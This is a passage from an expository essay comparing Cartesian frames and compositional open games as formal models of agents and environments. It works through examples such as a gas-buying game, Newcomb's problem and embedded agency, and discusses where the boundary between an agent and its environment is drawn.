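| Ask | orange | apple | chocolate | chocolate |
| Do not ask | orange | apple | orange | apple |

If her enjoyment is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, we can replace each snack with its number. The top row becomes 2, 2, 3, 3 and the bottom row 2, 2, 2, 2. The columns now come in identical pairs, so we can merge each pair and keep only two columns, "fruit" and "fruit and chocolate". Any map between two detailed tables is still a map after we simplify both this way.

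Going from a coarse table to a fine one is harder because each coarse world corresponds to several detailed ones. In the paper's construction, the environment determines the details, and the agent keeps the same options.

Garrabrant and colleagues hope that this will help with Savage's question of when the best act in a small world is also best in the grand world. They point to Joyce's approach of refining a decision problem step by step, but offer no test of their own. The gap shows in the case of Aumann's husband, whose small world has the columns "she survives" and "she dies", with sums of money in the cells. Refining "$100" into "$100 with her alive" and "$100 without her" produces four columns, including one where she survives the operation and he is a widower. We can delete the impossible columns, but only because we know what the small world left out. The formalism also has no probabilities,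 which Garrabrant and colleagues leave for later work, so it cannot express the husband's actual error, in which an observer infers 5/6 instead of 1/2.

### Games with open ends

In a Cartesian frame, we start with the whole situation and divide it. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, start with the parts. An open game takes in a state from whatever happened before it and passes a move forward. It also receives a utility from whatever happens later and returns a value, called coutility, to whatever came before. Its definition has four components:

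- a set of strategies;
- a play function, which gives the move for each strategy and state;
- a coplay function, which gives the coutility for each strategy, state and utility;
- a best-response relation, which depends on the state x and on a function k from moves to utilities.

The function k summarizes everything that would follow from each move. The simplest piece that contains a choice is called a decision. Its strategies are functions from states to moves, and a strategy is a best response if it picks a move that maximizes k. Other basic pieces, such as a payoff rule, contain no choice and only carry or transform information.

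Now suppose we join a piece G to a later piece H, and H uses strategy τ. The joined game evaluates G with a new function:

k′(y) = C(τ, y, k(P(τ, y))),

where P and C are H's play and coplay functions. For each move y that G could make, we work out how H would respond and what would follow, and then what H would return to G. The two strategies form an equilibrium if G's is a best response under k′ and H's is a best response in the state that G's move produces.

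Take the gas game, but let the firm decide first and the tenant see what it did. G is the firm's decision. H contains the tenant's decision and the payoff table, and it returns the firm's payoff. Nothing comes after H, so k′ depends only on the tenant's strategy:

| Tenant's strategy | k′(buy) | k′(do not buy) | Firm's best move | Is her reply to it best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heat | 2 | 0 | buy | yes |
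| Heat only if the firm has bought | 2 | 1 | buy | yes |
| Never heat | −1 | 1 | do not buy | yes |
| Heat only if the firm has not bought | −1 | 0 | do not buy | no |

The first three rows are equilibria. When the tenant never heats, the firm stays out because she would leave the heating off even if it had bought gas, although heating would then get her 3 instead of 1. The definition requires a best reply from her only to the move the firm actually makes. Game theorists often require a best reply to every possible move, but Ghani and colleagues leave this stricter condition for later work. Their first version also excludes randomized strategies. According to *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023), researchers have since extended open games to Bayesian games.

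The tenant is part of the function k′ in the firm's piece of the game, and the firm is part of the state in the tenant's piece. After we join the pieces, both are inside the game, and we could add a supplier before the firm without redefining the firm or the tenant. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) identifies this as the main advantage over an earlier method of joining games in sequence, which took the first game's utility function as given from outside.

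These joins have a direction, unlike Willems' interconnections. Moves travel forward in time and utilities travel backward, because players reason about the future. A modeller can bend a forward wire back to an earlier player, but not a backward wire forward.

### Which decisions belong to whom

A decision is different from a player, because one person may make several decisions. Suppose there are two switches, and everyone involved gets 1 if both are off, 2 if both are on and 0 otherwise. If two people control one switch each, leaving both off is an equilibrium, since neither gains by turning on one switch alone. If one person controls both, she will turn both on. Capucci, Ghani and colleagues use a similar example in *Translating Extensive Form Games to Open Games with Agency* (2021) and acknowledge that open games had lacked an explicit notion of player.

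Some formalisms separate a game into an arena, which contains the moves, information and payoffs, and a rule for how each player chooses among her strategies. The modeller can then assign the same decisions to one player or to several, which moves the boundary between players without changing the arena.

Without such labels, a model may not show how many players there are. Ghani and colleagues treat two open games as equal if their strategies can be matched so that the best responses agree. By this definition, the prisoner's dilemma equals a game in which one person picks the largest of four numbers. The two players' choices can combine in four ways, the one person has four options, and in each game one of the four is the best response to all of them. Ghani and colleagues regard this as a side effect of their definition that more elaborate mathematics would avoid.

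### What moving the line leaves unsettled

Newcomb's problem can be written as a Cartesian frame in two ways. Garrabrant and colleagues use a table with two columns, one where the opaque box is full and one where it is empty. The player does not control whether the box is full, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. The definition of a Cartesian frame also allows a table with the single column "the predictor foresees her choice". In that table, taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000, and the player does control whether the box is full. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether she has this control, and the mathematics does not settle which table is right.

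It does not determine who counts as an agent either. If we swap the rows and columns of the umbrella table, the weather has the options and the person is part of its environment. Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues say in a footnote to *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) that agency is a property of the model of a system, not of the system itself. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues for a similar conclusion. When someone uses a stick, we can count it as part of the person or of the environment, and the best policy can depend on which we choose. The paper leaves a precise definition of a reference frame to further research.

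A movable boundary is therefore a good answer to the complaint that the line is arbitrary, because we can work out what changes when we move it. It is a weaker answer to *Embedded Agency*, which objects that real agents have to optimize an environment that isn't a function and reason about themselves as physical systems. Subagents partly describe an agent made of parts, but every frame still contains a function from options to worlds, and its agent can freely choose any row. If we move everything into the environment, the agent has only one row left and so no choice to make.

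*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) shows in probabilistic terms what this leaves out. Suppose the tenant thinks two universes are equally likely. In one, she turns on the heating on 90 per cent of nights and gas is expensive, and in the other, she does so on 10 per cent of nights and gas is cheap. If she predicts her own actions along with everything else, turning on the heating raises her probability of expensive gas from 0.5 to 0.9. The obvious way to separate her from the world is to keep each universe's environment and probability but discard the prediction of her actions. Her probability of expensive gas then stays at 0.5 whatever she does.

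In his next project, finite factored sets, Garrabrant tries to avoid taking agency as a basic notion. The podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (AXRP, 2021) introduces the project with a chess example in which a player's guess about her opponent's next move influences her own move, which then influences the opponent's.

Neither Cartesian frames nor open games represent the computation needed to make a choice. The statement "the ten-thousandth digit of π is odd" has the same truth value in every world, so by Garrabrant's definition every agent observes it. As in Savage's theory, working out the digit takes no effort. In an open game, a player picks the best move without any calculation. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* also covers neural networks, where a procedure such as gradient descent improves the choice step by step, but its game players are still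 perfect optimizers.

Newer work on open games has not changed this. *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* extends them to approximate equilibria, in which players may choose moves slightly worse than the best one, but the extension does not describe how players calculate their moves. *Game Petri Nets* (2026), which models large systems made of many games, treats open games as a complementary tool for describing how information flows within a single game.
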